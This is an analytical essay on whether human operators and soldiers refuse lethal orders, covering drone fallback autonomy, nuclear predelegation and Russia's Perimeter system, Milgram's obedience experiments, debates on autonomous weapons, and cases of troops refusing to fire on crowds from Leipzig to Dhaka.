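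Some guided missiles come closer to searching for a target because they lock on only after launch. The crew relies on timing and aim to ensure that the missile will find only the intended target. The U.S. Department of Defense treats such missiles as semi-autonomous, even though their sensors pick out the object, because an operator has selected the target they are meant to find. Timing and aim can't give the same assurance for a drone that spends half an hour searching a wide area, because too many other things may come into view.

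The older weapon most like that drone is the mine. It may wait for years, and no one chooses the individual victim. Unlike the drone, a mine stays where someone put it. Many governments have banned mines designed to kill people, which makes the precedent awkward for anyone who says that search weapons are nothing new. Stop Killer Robots includes landmines among the weapons that claimed hundreds of thousands of victims before treaties prohibited them. The American directive on autonomy excludes mines and unguided munitions, so it does not help in comparing them with drones.

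The effect on human control also depends on which weapon the drone replaces. A drone with fallback autonomy that replaces a shell adds an operator who may see the target and may be able to abort. If it replaces a drone with a fail-safe default, that protection is lost. Both are probably happening in Ukraine, where drones have taken over work from artillery and the autonomy software then spread to drones that used to depend on their pilots.

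### When the superior cannot be reached

Nuclear planners had to consider the loss of a link long before drone pilots did. Blair (2014) argues that during the Cold War an attacker could easily have "decapitated" either superpower by killing its leaders or cutting them off from their nuclear forces. Under a purely fail-safe arrangement, in which only the president could order retaliation, the Soviet Union might have escaped retaliation by destroying his communications, which would have given it a reason to strike Washington first.

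In the mid-1950s President Eisenhower began approving predelegation instructions, which let commanders use nuclear weapons under specified emergency conditions, starting with air defence, according to Burr (2001), who published the instructions for the National Security Archive. They were meant mainly for a nuclear attack after which "immediate communications have become impossible", in the 1959 wording quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, addressed to the head of America's bomber force, requires both that an attack on the United States has really occurred, as confirmed by procedures the president had approved, and that it is impossible to communicate with the Joint Chiefs.

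As in fallback autonomy, a lost link triggers a power to strike, but here the power goes to a person. A commander with permission to retaliate may decide not to, whereas software instructed to continue will do so. Other people could still intervene after the commander ordered a strike, because the aircraft had crews who could turn back. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* tells the commander to alert his "manned retaliatory forces" that they may be recalled before they reach the target area.

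Most detailed accounts of the Soviet system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, include a human in the launch sequence, so it is a weaker match for a drone that attacks alone than it first seems. RAND, an American research organisation, describes the system as automated and says it allows a nuclear launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders, but this does not mean that no human is involved. In an interview carried by KPBS (2009), the journalist Nicholas Thompson explained that someone at the defence ministry switches the system on in a crisis. It looks for evidence of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and then tries to contact the ministry. It shuts itself off if anyone answers; otherwise, the power to launch passes to a junior official in a bunker.

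Accounts differ over who would be in the bunker. Thompson's article, as quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, says it could be a senior minister sent in during the crisis or a 25-year-old fresh from military academy. West Hawaii Today (2012) describes a handful of duty officers, citing Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on the system and visited its bunkers in the early 1980s.

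*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) summarises a 1993 interview with Viktor Surikov, a Soviet designer who said that he and his subordinates had designed a fully automatic trigger, with nobody in the bunker. If the leaders were dead or out of contact, sensors for ground shock waves, light and radiation would have launched the command missiles, which pass the order to the rest of the force. Surikov's director and the party secretary in charge of military industry approved the design. Marshal Akhromeev then rejected it on the advice of a general he trusted, and the trigger "was never realized".

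The summary is based on an interviewer's notes of one man's recollections, so it is not conclusive, but it fits the accounts that put duty officers in the bunker. If it is right, Soviet commanders considered removing the last person from the decision and chose to keep him, even though they were preparing for a case in which all his superiors might be dead.

Keeping the officer would not have guaranteed a refusal. Thompson (2009), writing in Wired, pictures a soldier alone underground with a checklist he has been trained to follow, surrounded by evidence that his country has been destroyed. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do, Yarynich answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button." The officer would also have only sensor readings and a dead communications line to go on, which is less than a drone pilot can see through a camera.

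Even so, people in such posts have sometimes declined to follow a machine. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) gives Stanislav Petrov as perhaps the most famous case. In September 1983 he was the duty officer when Soviet computers reported incoming American missiles, and he decided that the report was false. Nobody had ordered him to launch, so he is closer to the pilot who aborts on seeing a child than to a soldier who defies his superiors.

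Perimeter may also have made Soviet leaders less likely to decide hastily. Thompson told KPBS that after a radar warning, they might have had only ten minutes to retaliate before they died. With Perimeter switched on, he said, they could wait to find out whether the radar had picked up missiles or a flock of geese. He thought it had made the world safer overall. By contrast, a drone pilot may have to decide sooner to benefit from target lock.

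## How often remote operators refuse, and what refusal is worth

No army seems to publish how often its drone crews refuse to strike. A count would be hard to keep, because a pilot who pretends he can't find the target leaves no record of having refused. The limited evidence comes from a few reported cases and, less directly, from surveys and laboratory experiments.

### Refusals in the air war over Syria

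Some of the best-documented refusals involve Talon Anvil, a secret American unit that chose targets for air strikes on Islamic State in Syria between 2014 and 2019. The New York Times described its methods in December 2021, relying on officials who spoke anonymously. According to the summary in Stars and Stripes (2021), the unit sometimes had fewer than 20 members, and a non-commissioned officer often ran its shifts. The officials said that most of its targets were fighters, but that it repeatedly sidestepped the rules for protecting civilians, for example by claiming self-defence for strikes far from any fighting.

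Pilots refused to drop bombs on targets they found questionable. Air Force intelligence analysts argued with the unit about whether targets were fighters or children. Members of the unit itself occasionally refused to take part in strikes.

This is decent evidence that people refuse, but it doesn't show how often, because the officials didn't say how many refusals there were and the unit launched thousands of bombs and missiles. The pilots may also have been in their aircraft, which would make them a poor comparison for remote operators. The analysts and the unit's own members are a closer comparison, since they presumably judged targets from video.

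The refusals do not seem to have restrained the unit. A pilot who refused to drop a bomb may well have saved the people below that day, but the unit could look for another pilot. Officials told the Times that the chain of command ignored the concerns its members reported. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon and the State Department, said that the rate of civilian casualties in Syria rose significantly every year the unit operated and was ten times the rate in similar operations in Afghanistan. Several current and former senior special operations officers denied any widespread carelessness.

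Two sources also said that members of the unit habitually turned drone cameras away at key moments so that investigators would have no video. An analyst watching the feed would have lost sight of the scene, just as if an enemy had jammed the signal.

Aborts to protect bystanders are probably much more common than any of this, but the rules usually require them, so even a full count would be weak evidence about refusal.

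### What soldiers say they would do

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist who directs the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and Geraldine Santoso, a doctoral student, polled 818 active-duty American troops in June 2025. They report in *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (Air Force Times, 2025) that 9 percent said they would "obey any order", 9 percent did not know and 2 percent would not comment. The remaining 80 percent, according to UMass Amherst (2025), understand their duty to uphold the law even against orders.

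The troops were less firm about particular orders. Between a third and a half said they would refuse an order to torture prisoners, use a nuclear weapon against a city, or shoot or starve civilians. When the nuclear question came first, 69 percent said they would drop the bomb, compared with 56 percent when Carpenter and Santoso first asked people to think about unlawful orders. Reminding them that shooting civilians breaks international law raised their willingness to disobey by 8 percentage points. If a few minutes' thought makes that much difference, an operator with seconds to decide may behave quite differently from the same person in a briefing room.

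Some of the troops said they would confront their superiors. Others said they would resist less openly, by asking questions, creating a diversion, going absent without leave or becoming "violently ill". These methods would delay a drone that needs its operator's approval to attack, but not one that attacks unless the operator stops it. Air Force Times also cites the criminologist Eva Whitehead, who studied real cases of troops disobeying illegal orders. She found that even indirect disobedience helps others find the courage to disobey, although people who refuse openly are the most effective.

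Carpenter does not claim that the poll predicts behaviour, and in a column quoted in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders* she calls whether troops would really disobey "a murkier question". The poll probably overstates refusal, since ticking a box carries no risk, while disobeying a lawful order can lead to a court martial. The poll's examples are also flagrant crimes. A drone operator is more likely to be unsure who is in a truck, and that doubt is easier to dismiss.

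Refusing openly may also look riskier now than it did in June 2025. In November 2025, American lawmakers who had served in the military or intelligence services made a video telling troops to refuse unlawful orders. *Refusing Unlawful Orders*, a fact sheet from the Washington watchdog group POGO, says the president accused them of sedition and the Department of Defense announced an investigation of one senator.

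### Milgram's experiments

The best-known research on obedience is a set of experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran at Yale University in 1961 and 1962. In the basic procedure (Milgram, 1963), an experimenter ordered a volunteer, the "teacher", to give electric shocks to a "learner", supposedly as part of a study of learning. The switches ran from 15 to 450 volts in 30 steps, and the teacher had to move up a step after each mistake the learner made. The learner was an actor and received no shocks.

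Textbooks usually report that almost two-thirds of the teachers went all the way to 450 volts, but that figure comes from just one of many versions of the experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) collected the figures for 23 versions. The following are the most relevant to drone crews.

| Version | Teachers who went to 450 volts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Victim in another room, no cries | 26 of 40 | 65% |
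| Victim in another room, cries audible | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Victim in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Teacher holds the victim's hand to the plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Experimenter leaves, can be telephoned | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 | 37.5% |
| Two fellow teachers refuse | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Someone else presses the switch | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
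| Teacher chooses the voltage himself | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

The last row shows that almost no teachers went up to the highest voltage when nobody ordered them to raise it. This suggests that they were not looking for an excuse to hurt anyone.

In Milgram's experiments, obedience fell as the victim came closer to the "teacher" giving the shocks. It was highest in an early pilot study in which the victim gave no response at all and, according to Scientific American, almost every teacher went to 450 volts. A drone pilot can't hear the victim either, but the camera may show a good deal that a teacher could not see through a wall, such as a family climbing into a truck. Obedience among drone crews is therefore probably somewhere between the levels Milgram found with a silent victim and with a victim in the same room, though none of his 23 versions showed the victim on a screen.

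Obedience also fell when the experimenter was further away. JoVE's *Milgram's Obedience to Authority* says that in the version with the 22.5 percent result, the experimenter gave orders by telephone. Haslam and colleagues write that he told the teacher to carry on alone and left a phone number. Either way, he could not see what the teacher was doing. A drone crew's superiors may be hundreds of miles away and still watch the same video as the pilot, as Chamayou's four-star general did from his office. In some ways, this makes them more like an experimenter in the room.

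A more recent experiment varied the experimenter's distance and the learner's distance separately. Dariusz Doliński and Tomasz Grzyb, psychologists at SWPS University in Poland, randomly assigned 160 people to four seating arrangements and, for ethical reasons, stopped at 150 volts. Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024) reports that 69 of 80 people obeyed every instruction with the experimenter in the room, compared with 59 of 80 when he was next door. With the learner in the room, 57 of 80 obeyed, compared with 70 of 80 when the learner was behind a wall. The first pair of counts adds up to 128 people and the second to 127, so one count must be off by one. Obedience was highest with the experimenter present and the learner out of sight, which is roughly the position of a pilot whose commander is watching his feed.

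Other people in the crew could matter more than either distance. When two fellow teachers, both actors, defied the experimenter, only 4 of 40 real teachers carried on to the end. When the actors instead pressed the teacher to obey, 29 of 40 gave the maximum shock, compared with 25 without that pressure. One operator who refuses out loud might therefore lead others to refuse. In another version, where the learner was a friend or relative, only 3 of 20 teachers obeyed to the end, but that result is more relevant to soldiers facing crowds of their own people than to remote operators.

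In the version of Milgram's experiment where someone else pressed the switch, the teacher only read out the word pairs, and 37 of 40 did so until the end. People who plan a route or fit a warhead have a similar part in a strike, which is a reason to doubt that they would refuse. If the operator can no longer stop the attack, the remaining decisions lie with people who may find it easier to think that the killing is someone else's job. The launch crew is a partial exception, since launching a weapon that will attack alone is a lot like pressing the switch.

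### How far the laboratory resembles a drone crew

Small differences in the table mean little, since two of Milgram's versions differed only in their actors, yet 26 of 40 teachers obeyed in one and 20 of 40 in the other. The broad patterns are more reliable. Haslam and colleagues pooled 740 people from 21 versions, of whom 43.6 percent went to 450 volts. They found that the closeness of the victim, the distance of the experimenter, rebellious peers and having someone else press the switch all made a statistical difference to obedience.

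It is harder to establish whether the teachers believed the shocks were real. Gina Perry, who worked on that analysis, has argued from Milgram's own papers that only about half of his subjects fully believed the experiment was real, and that two-thirds of that half disobeyed. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a recent critique, accepts that the situation influenced people but argues that the gloomy account of human nature drawn from the experiments rests on selective reporting.

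Obedience has been even higher in some experiments with real shocks. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* reports that only 27 of about 800 volunteers (about 3 percent) disobeyed, 21 of them for the victim's sake. The shocks were presumably much milder than 450 volts, so the volunteers had less reason to stop. In related experiments, people who followed orders to shock someone felt less responsibility and empathy than people who chose freely.

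Milgram, in *Obedience to Authority*, acknowledged enormous differences between his laboratory and a war. He expected a general to have more power than an experimenter, who could not punish anyone. The learner in his experiment was an innocent man who had agreed to help with a study, whereas an operator may believe that the person on screen is about to kill his friends. Both differences would make refusal rarer in war. Training in the law of war might make it more common, at least when an order is plainly criminal.

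The timing of refusal also differs. None of Milgram's teachers refused to give the first shock, but they had up to 30 chances to stop, and the victim's protests grew as the voltage rose. A drone pilot may have only one chance, and the person he is about to kill can't plead with him.

Refusal in these experiments ranges from about 3 percent to 90 percent depending on the setup, so none of the rates can replace the 10 percent assumed in the earlier calculation. Still, the experiments indicate that a live picture of the victim probably encourages refusal and that a superior watching the same picture probably discourages it.

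### Approving what the software proposes

An operator's veto is worth less if he approves whatever the software suggests. Psychologists call the tendency to trust a machine's advice too readily "automation bias". *Programmed to Obey*, a 2025 article by the Israeli legal scholars Shany and Shereshevsky, reports critics' argument that this bias can leave human control over military targeting software largely nominal. The argument doesn't establish how often drone operators accept bad suggestions.

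The harm from losing an operator depends heavily on how often he refuses wrong targets. Suppose software proposes 100 targets and 10 of them are wrong. If the operator catches eight of the mistakes, losing him raises the number of wrongful strikes from two to ten. If he catches only one, the number rises from nine to ten. In that second case, fallback autonomy would make little difference to the victims, mainly because the operator was already missing most of the mistakes.

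There is reason to expect operators under pressure to be closer to the second case. A pilot who locks on from far away may see an object only a few pixels wide, and he risks losing his link if he waits for a better view. The famous counterexample of Petrov, who disbelieved his computers, is only one case.

Automation bias weakens vetoes based on doubt about the target more than vetoes based on reluctance to kill. It affects whether an operator believes a truck is military, but has much less effect on an operator who accepts that it is and still does not want to kill the driver.

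### The freedom to hold back

The loss of operators' veto could matter even if they very rarely refuse. Shany and Shereshevsky grant, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons could follow the law of war at least as well as soldiers do, but they still object to them. The law permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets under certain conditions but never requires them to attack every one. Weapons that attack every target the law allows could turn war from selective use of permitted force into constant, full use of it.

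One of their examples comes from George Orwell, by way of the philosopher Michael Walzer. Fighting in the Spanish Civil War, Orwell saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. He could lawfully have shot the man, but he didn't, partly because of the trousers. (He also admitted to being a poor shot.)

Two earlier writers had set out much of the argument. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus wrote in 2018 that killer robots lack a central part of human agency, "the ability to do otherwise: not to shoot the target". Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, was concerned about killings that are lawful but awful. He argued that if a weapon uses force to the full extent the law allows, it will kill people whom a human soldier would have spared.

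Heyns's argument is mostly about lives. Shany and Shereshevsky put more weight on choice itself, including choices made on a whim, and on the target's hope that his fate is not sealed. They regard both as part of human dignity. Their case therefore depends less on how often soldiers hold back, but it is also harder to weigh against a weapon that kills fewer civilians. Still, the hope that a drone pilot might relent is of little use to the target if pilots almost never do.

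They accept that other considerations could override their objection, particularly if autonomous weapons performed far better than people and greatly reduced suffering. They also accept that the objection would weaken if engineers one day built weapons that imitate human restraint and sometimes spare lawful targets, as they might. But they see few signs that states plan to build such weapons, and point out that this restraint would still be programmed.

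Their objection applies to some kinds of fallback autonomy much more than others. Shany and Shereshevsky count human control as meaningful if an operator can intervene in the targeting decision at some point in the engagement. A pilot who marks a truck before losing his link has arguably intervened, but one whose drone searches for trucks without a link has not. Leveringhaus sounds stricter because he wants human agency at the moment force is delivered, but one of his examples is the freedom not to throw a grenade, which can't be recalled once thrown. On both views, losing the ability to confirm the target is much worse than losing control in the last few seconds before impact.

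### Unlawful orders and lawful targets

Sparing a lawful target differs from refusing an unlawful order. American troops have a duty to disobey unlawful orders, and courts can punish them for carrying one out. Carpenter and Santoso asked about such orders. Orwell had no legal duty to spare the man, since shooting him would have been lawful.

The law of war lets soldiers spare a legitimate target, but their own army may not. American military law requires troops to obey lawful orders. Orwell could let the man go because, as far as his story shows, nobody had ordered him to shoot that particular man. But an operator ordered to destroy a particular truck disobeys a lawful order if he spares the driver out of pity, and he risks a court martial. Shany and Shereshevsky place the choice with the soldier "and others in the chain of command", and in a drone strike those others may make most of the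 decision.

Engineers might also find restraint easier to replace when it follows a rule that someone can write down, because software could in principle reject a target that breaks the rule. Restraint like that in the case of the trousers might be harder to replace, because nobody could have written a rule about them in advance.

### Anger as well as mercy

Heller, a law professor at the University of Copenhagen, thinks critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps his temper. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, he cites decades of psychological research on how bias, stress and exhaustion distort people's decisions, especially in combat. He argues that compassion has nothing to do with whether a soldier complies with the law, that its benefits are far smaller than the damage done by stress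 and anger, and that it can itself lead to bad outcomes. A comparison that counts the enemies soldiers spare should also count the civilians they murder.

He also argues that the people who choose what kinds of person or object an autonomous weapon will attack have made the decision to kill, and that the weapon itself decides nothing. He is right about responsibility, but those people decide without seeing the man on the trench.

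Shany and Shereshevsky accept that anger and cruelty count against any argument from soldiers' emotions, and partly for that reason they base their own argument on choice. But an army can't give operators the freedom to be merciful without also giving them opportunities to be cruel. Heller can fairly cite Talon Anvil, since people chose the bad strikes and other people ignored the objections. His prediction that machines will comply with the law better than soldiers ever have is less certain, because it depends on software that nobody has yet proven in a real war.

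Heller's reply is also stronger for some weapons than for others. An angry operator does most of his harm when he chooses a target. Once he has marked the truck, he can abort the strike to spare the driver, but he can't use that power to add another victim, although sparing an enemy may lead to deaths on his own side later. If the link then fails, the driver loses the chance that the operator will change his mind, and gains no protection from the anger that may have led the operator to mark him. When a drone searches alone, neither the operator's anger nor his mercy affects the choice of target, and Heller could be right that civilians would be safer if the software were good enough.

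## When soldiers refuse to fire on their own people

An operator who spares one truck driver is unlikely to worry his government. Rulers have more reason to fear soldiers and police who won't act against a crowd, because a government that can't clear the streets of its capital may fall within days. Arendt and Malinowski both relied on such cases, but few of the best-known ones involved a soldier who heard an order to shoot and simply refused.

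### Leipzig, October 1989

In the autumn of 1989, opponents of East Germany's communist government marched through Leipzig on Monday evenings. On Sunday 8 October the country's leader, Erich Honecker, told regional party chiefs by telegram to stop any further "riots" before they began. According to Hertle's *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen*, about 8,000 police, soldiers, secret police and factory militiamen were to keep a march from forming or, if one formed anyway, split it up, surround the separate groups and arrest the leaders. The authorities openly threatened to use weapons.

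More than 70,000 people marched in Leipzig. Officers at the interior ministry in Berlin watched on a silent live video feed as tens of thousands appeared within 15 minutes. At 6.35 p.m. the Leipzig police chief, Gerhard Straßenburg, got the interior minister to agree that his forces would only protect themselves. Helmut Hackenberg, who ran the operation for the party, then ordered them to leave the marchers alone unless attacked. Hackenberg had also asked Egon Krenz, a senior party leader in Berlin, whether to break up the march at the main station, but by the time Krenz called back, the marchers had passed it.

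Hertle mentions nobody who disobeyed an order to fire. With permission, the commanders dropped a plan they no longer thought could work. The refusals came from lower ranks, mostly beforehand. Only one militia battalion turned out at full strength, and half the militiamen stayed at home or changed sides. The Los Angeles Times (1989) also reports that Leipzig radio broadcast an appeal for calm, which the conductor Kurt Masur had drawn up with three local party officials. Krenz's supporters later pointed to his personal intercession, but by Hertle's timeline it came too late to matter.

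### A general who would not lead his troops

Earlier that year, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, had refused much more plainly, but his refusal made far less difference. On 18 May 1989, at his regional headquarters in Beijing, his superiors told him to send 15,000 soldiers and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles into the capital, with weapons and ammunition, to impose martial law in response to the protests around Tiananmen Square.

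A six-hour video of General Xu Qinxian's court martial appeared online on 25 November 2025, according to Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025). Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025) dates the trial to 17 March 1990. In the transcript version in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), Xu says he first asked practical questions, including what "other weapons" meant, and was told heavy machine guns. He then objected that this was a mass political movement and called for a political solution. If the leaders had to use force, he said, the police should be enough, and the army could stay in the suburbs as a deterrent. He added that the lines were clear in a battle, but here "good people and bad people are mixed together".

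His superiors insisted that he at least pass on the order. He did so over a secure telephone line and told the army's political commissar that he would not command the operation himself. At his trial he said that the unit should carry out the order but that he, as an individual, had been unwilling to take part. He had an obvious motive to say this to a military court, but the prosecutor and the commissar agreed that he had passed the order on. His lawyer called it "passive non-execution", as opposed to inciting others to rebel.

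The army went in without Xu, and too few other commanders followed his example to stop it. Soldiers fired on protesters and bystanders on 3 and 4 June, killing hundreds of people and by some estimates thousands, according to The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square*. Xu got five years in prison, according to *The general who refused to crush Tiananmen's protesters*. Foreign news agencies reported his refusal at the time, and leaflets in the square called him a hero of democracy.

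### Moscow, August 1991

On 18 August 1991 a group that included the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB, the security service, detained President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea. The next day it sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, president of the Russian republic, led the resistance from the republic's parliament building, the White House.

Yeltsin gave his account in an interview a few days later, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Yeltsin Says Yes to 20 Men*. He said the KGB's Alpha Group had orders to storm the building at 6 p.m. on 20 August, but its commanders balked. Their superiors called in about 20 of them one at a time and threatened them with court martial and execution. None gave in, and they refused again when their superiors gathered them all in a gym. The attack slipped to 8 p.m., then 10, then 1 a.m., then 3, and by dawn it still had not happened.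 The Moscow Times (2019) also reports that, after three young men had died at a barricade, the plotters halted the attack largely because too many commanders refused.

Some generals were less heroic. Pavel Grachev, who commanded the airborne troops, had joined planning sessions before the coup. He later testified that when he heard the plan to attack the White House, he had doubts about it but did not voice them. Golts (2011), in *The Military's Role in Defeating the Coup*, repeats Grachev's claim that on the evening of the 19th he refused an order to arrest Yeltsin. Grachev then telephoned Alpha's commander, who agreed to refuse as well. But Grachev had also led both sides to believe he supported them, and Golts thinks he mainly wanted to end up with the winner.

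Golts gives other reasons that have little to do with conscience. In Tbilisi in 1989, a general had broken up a peaceful demonstration on the Kremlin's orders and then taken the blame for the deaths. In 1991 the plotters would not put their orders in writing, so officers suspected that they too would be blamed. Soviet troops had often fired on civilians before, for example at Novocherkassk in 1962. The defence minister, himself one of the plotters, gave the final order to halt after a deputy told him how many people surrounded the building.

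### A refusal that probably never happened

Most accounts of Tunisia's revolution say that in January 2011 President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali ordered his army chief, General Rachid Ammar, to fire on protesters, and that Ammar's refusal forced Ben Ali to flee. Signé and Smida's *Actions of the Tunisian Army in Gafsa in 2008* dates the refusal to 12 January and treats it as fact. Malinowski included Ben Ali in his list of rulers whose troops would not fire.

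That April, Ammar testified that the story was a false rumour and that he had received no instructions to shoot demonstrators. New Lines Magazine's *How Disinformation Fueled the Tunisian Revolution*, an essay by the political scientist Sharan Grewal, traces the rumour to Yassine Ayari, a blogger and colonel's son who later said he had made it up to destabilise the regime. No one can confirm that Ayari was its only source, but Ammar had little to gain by denying a story that had made him a national hero. Daily News Egypt's *Tunisian army emerges strong from people’s revolt* quotes a former French military chief who said that Ben Ali had fired Ammar for refusing. But Ammar was running the interior ministry's operations room on 14 January, which is hard to reconcile with his having been fired.

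Ammar's soldiers guarded public buildings, which freed the police to confront the crowds. But many junior soldiers looked away when protesters attacked the police stations they were supposed to defend. This made the false rumour of a defection easier to believe, and the police began to think that the army would not back them up, which led to real defections. On 13 January some of the police handed in their weapons at army barracks. The next day Samir Tarhouni, who led a police anti-terrorism unit, took 11 men to the airport and captured 28 of the president's in-laws. Other units joined him until he had about 170 men, and Ben Ali left the country that evening.

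### Dhaka and Antananarivo

The fall of Sheikh Hasina, prime minister of Bangladesh, comes closer to the usual story. On Sunday 4 August 2024, at least 91 people died in clashes over student-led protests, and her government imposed an indefinite curfew. That evening the army chief, General Waker-uz-Zaman, met his generals online. Two serving officers told Reuters that the generals decided troops would not fire on civilians to enforce the curfew. On Monday tens of thousands of people marched into the capital, Dhaka, and Hasina flew to India.

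An army spokesman confirmed the meeting but called it a regular one. The timing of the general's warning to Hasina is uncertain. Reuters places it after the meeting, while the EU's asylum agency, EUAA, reports a message to her office on the Monday afternoon, when protesters were about to storm her residence. The Week's *Revealed* (2026), which summarises a later newspaper investigation, adds that the military leadership had concluded her government could not last. A retired brigadier told Reuters that the soldiers were uneasy because they were out in the streets and could see what was happening, and that this probably put pressure on their chief.

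In Madagascar in October 2025, soldiers made the appeal themselves. Africanews' *Madagascar* (2025) reports that Colonel Mickaël Randrianirina, of the army unit CAPSAT, urged other troops to refuse orders "to shoot at your friends", close their gates and wait for his unit's instructions. The unit joined the protesters in the capital, Antananarivo, and declared the next day that it controlled the armed forces. President Andry Rajoelina called this an illegal attempt to seize power, and DW's *Madagascar* (2025) reported a day later that he had apparently fled. The same unit had helped him take power 16 years earlier, so its refusal to shoot was also a bid to choose the country's ruler. AFP's *Madagascar army unit claims control, president says power-grab underway* (2025) describes CAPSAT as a contingent of administrative and technical officers, so its refusal is slight evidence against Berkowitz's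 view that technicians find it easier than others to keep serving a tyrant.

### Syria after 2011

Mass defection does not always bring a ruler down, at least not soon. From 2011 many soldiers deserted Bashar al-Assad's army in Syria, and some took up arms against him. But the units he relied on most stayed loyal and kept firing. Malinowski wrote for Human Rights Watch in 2012 that even Assad had to consider that his troops had a breaking point. They reached it only in December 2024, when the army collapsed under a rebel offensive. Deserting may spare a soldier from having to shoot, but it also leaves fewer doubters in the army.

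### Counting defections

In 2008, Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to topple a government, end an occupation or break away from a state. It counted defections only when security forces systematically failed to carry out orders on a large scale. Among campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, defections multiplied the odds of success by 4.4. The figure was 46.5 for nonviolent campaigns alone and 2.1 for violent ones, though the 2.1 could easily be due to chance.

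The 46.5 multiplies the odds of success, not the probability, so the effect is smaller than it looks. Suppose a campaign has a 20 percent chance of success, which is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by 46.5 gives odds of 11.6 to 1, or a 92 percent chance. That is still a very large effect, but it makes success 4.6 times as likely, not 46 times. The estimate also comes from only 94 campaigns. Nonviolent campaigns can succeed without defections, which occurred in 52 percent of the successful ones.

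It is much harder to tell whether defection causes success. Stephan and Chenoweth describe each campaign by its peak year, so their data do not record whether soldiers defected before or after the government weakened, and they acknowledge that the design cannot establish causality. Soldiers have good reason to wait and see who is winning. According to a summary in Peace Science Digest, another statistical study argues that security forces are more likely to stick with a government they expect to prevail. Grachev sided openly with Yeltsin once the plotters were clearly losing, and Bangladesh's generals seem to have abandoned a prime minister they already thought would lose power. If many defectors are like them, part of the measured effect comes from soldiers leaving governments that were about to fall anyway.

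Stephan and Chenoweth also expected nonviolent campaigns to produce more defections than violent ones, but found no significant difference. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, argue that such measures of defection lump together different kinds of disloyalty. They find that nonviolent campaigns make security forces more likely to shirk, criticise the government or withdraw their support, while desertion and switching sides are more likely in violent campaigns. The militiamen who stayed away in Leipzig and the deserters in Syria both fit this pattern.

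The wider research is disputed. In their book *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Chenoweth and Stephan (2011) argue that nonviolent campaigns have been more than twice as effective as violent ones. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, report that the book misstated some results and that others do not hold under modest changes to the statistical model. The book's website now has an erratum and corrected tables from April 2026. Chenoweth, in *Data Projects*, lists a reply from August that calls the evidence "surprisingly strong". The dispute is mostly about nonviolence, and the link between defection and success could hold whichever side is right. But the book's estimate that defections raise the probability of success by 60 percent, as cited in E-International Relations' *Why Civil Resistance Works*, predates the corrections.

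### How refusal spreads

A ruler who wants to clear a square full of people needs hundreds or thousands of soldiers to obey at about the same time. Whether each soldier obeys depends heavily on what he expects the others to do. If he refuses alone, he risks a court martial, but if his whole regiment refuses, there may be nobody left to arrest him. If the government then falls, the soldiers who fired may be put on trial.

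Neither rulers nor protesters can easily predict whether an army will fire on its own people, partly because a small difference in soldiers' attitudes can change how many refuse. Suppose that, in a group of ten, one soldier will refuse whatever happens, another will refuse after seeing one refusal, a third after seeing two, and so on up to the last, who needs to see nine. When the order comes, all ten end up refusing. But if the soldier who needed to see one refusal is replaced by one who needs to see two, only the first soldier refuses and the other nine fire.

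Contact with a crowd probably makes soldiers more willing to join it. Tunisian protesters attacked the police but cheered and hugged the soldiers, and Ayari wrote that he had started his rumour partly to encourage this. Randrianirina appealed to the same feeling with the word "friends". Conscription can help, because it fills an army with people much like those in the street. Tunisia's soldiers were conscripts with no training in repression, whereas the police had plenty. But the Soviet army also relied on conscripts, and that did not protect the demonstrators at Novocherkassk. Rulers know about these sympathies, and many keep special units to put down unrest.

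The size of a crowd matters even to commanders who feel no sympathy for it. In Leipzig and Moscow, the men in charge backed down after learning how many people were there. Clearing the crowds would have required a massacre, and each officer had to consider whether his own men would carry it out and who would be held responsible later.

News of what other units are doing can determine whether soldiers refuse. When Grachev called Alpha's commander, each man learned that he would not be refusing alone. Randrianirina gave a whole army the same assurance at once. In Tunisia the news was false, but it had the same effect because people found it plausible.

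### An operator on his own

Of these people, Xu may be the most like a drone operator, even though he commanded 15,000 troops. He refused alone and told his superiors they could remove him, and they carried on without him. An operator who refuses to strike is even easier to replace, because the next one may only have to sit down at the same controls. In Leipzig, by contrast, nobody could have replaced half the militia on the afternoon of the march. Alpha's commanders delayed the attack on the White House for a whole night, longer than a lone pilot's refusal will usually delay a strike, and the coup collapsed the next day.

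Operators may also not know what their colleagues are doing. If the ten soldiers in the example sat in separate rooms, only the first would refuse, because the others wouldn't know he had. The people on an operator's screen cannot talk to him or embrace him, and he doesn't have to walk home through their streets.

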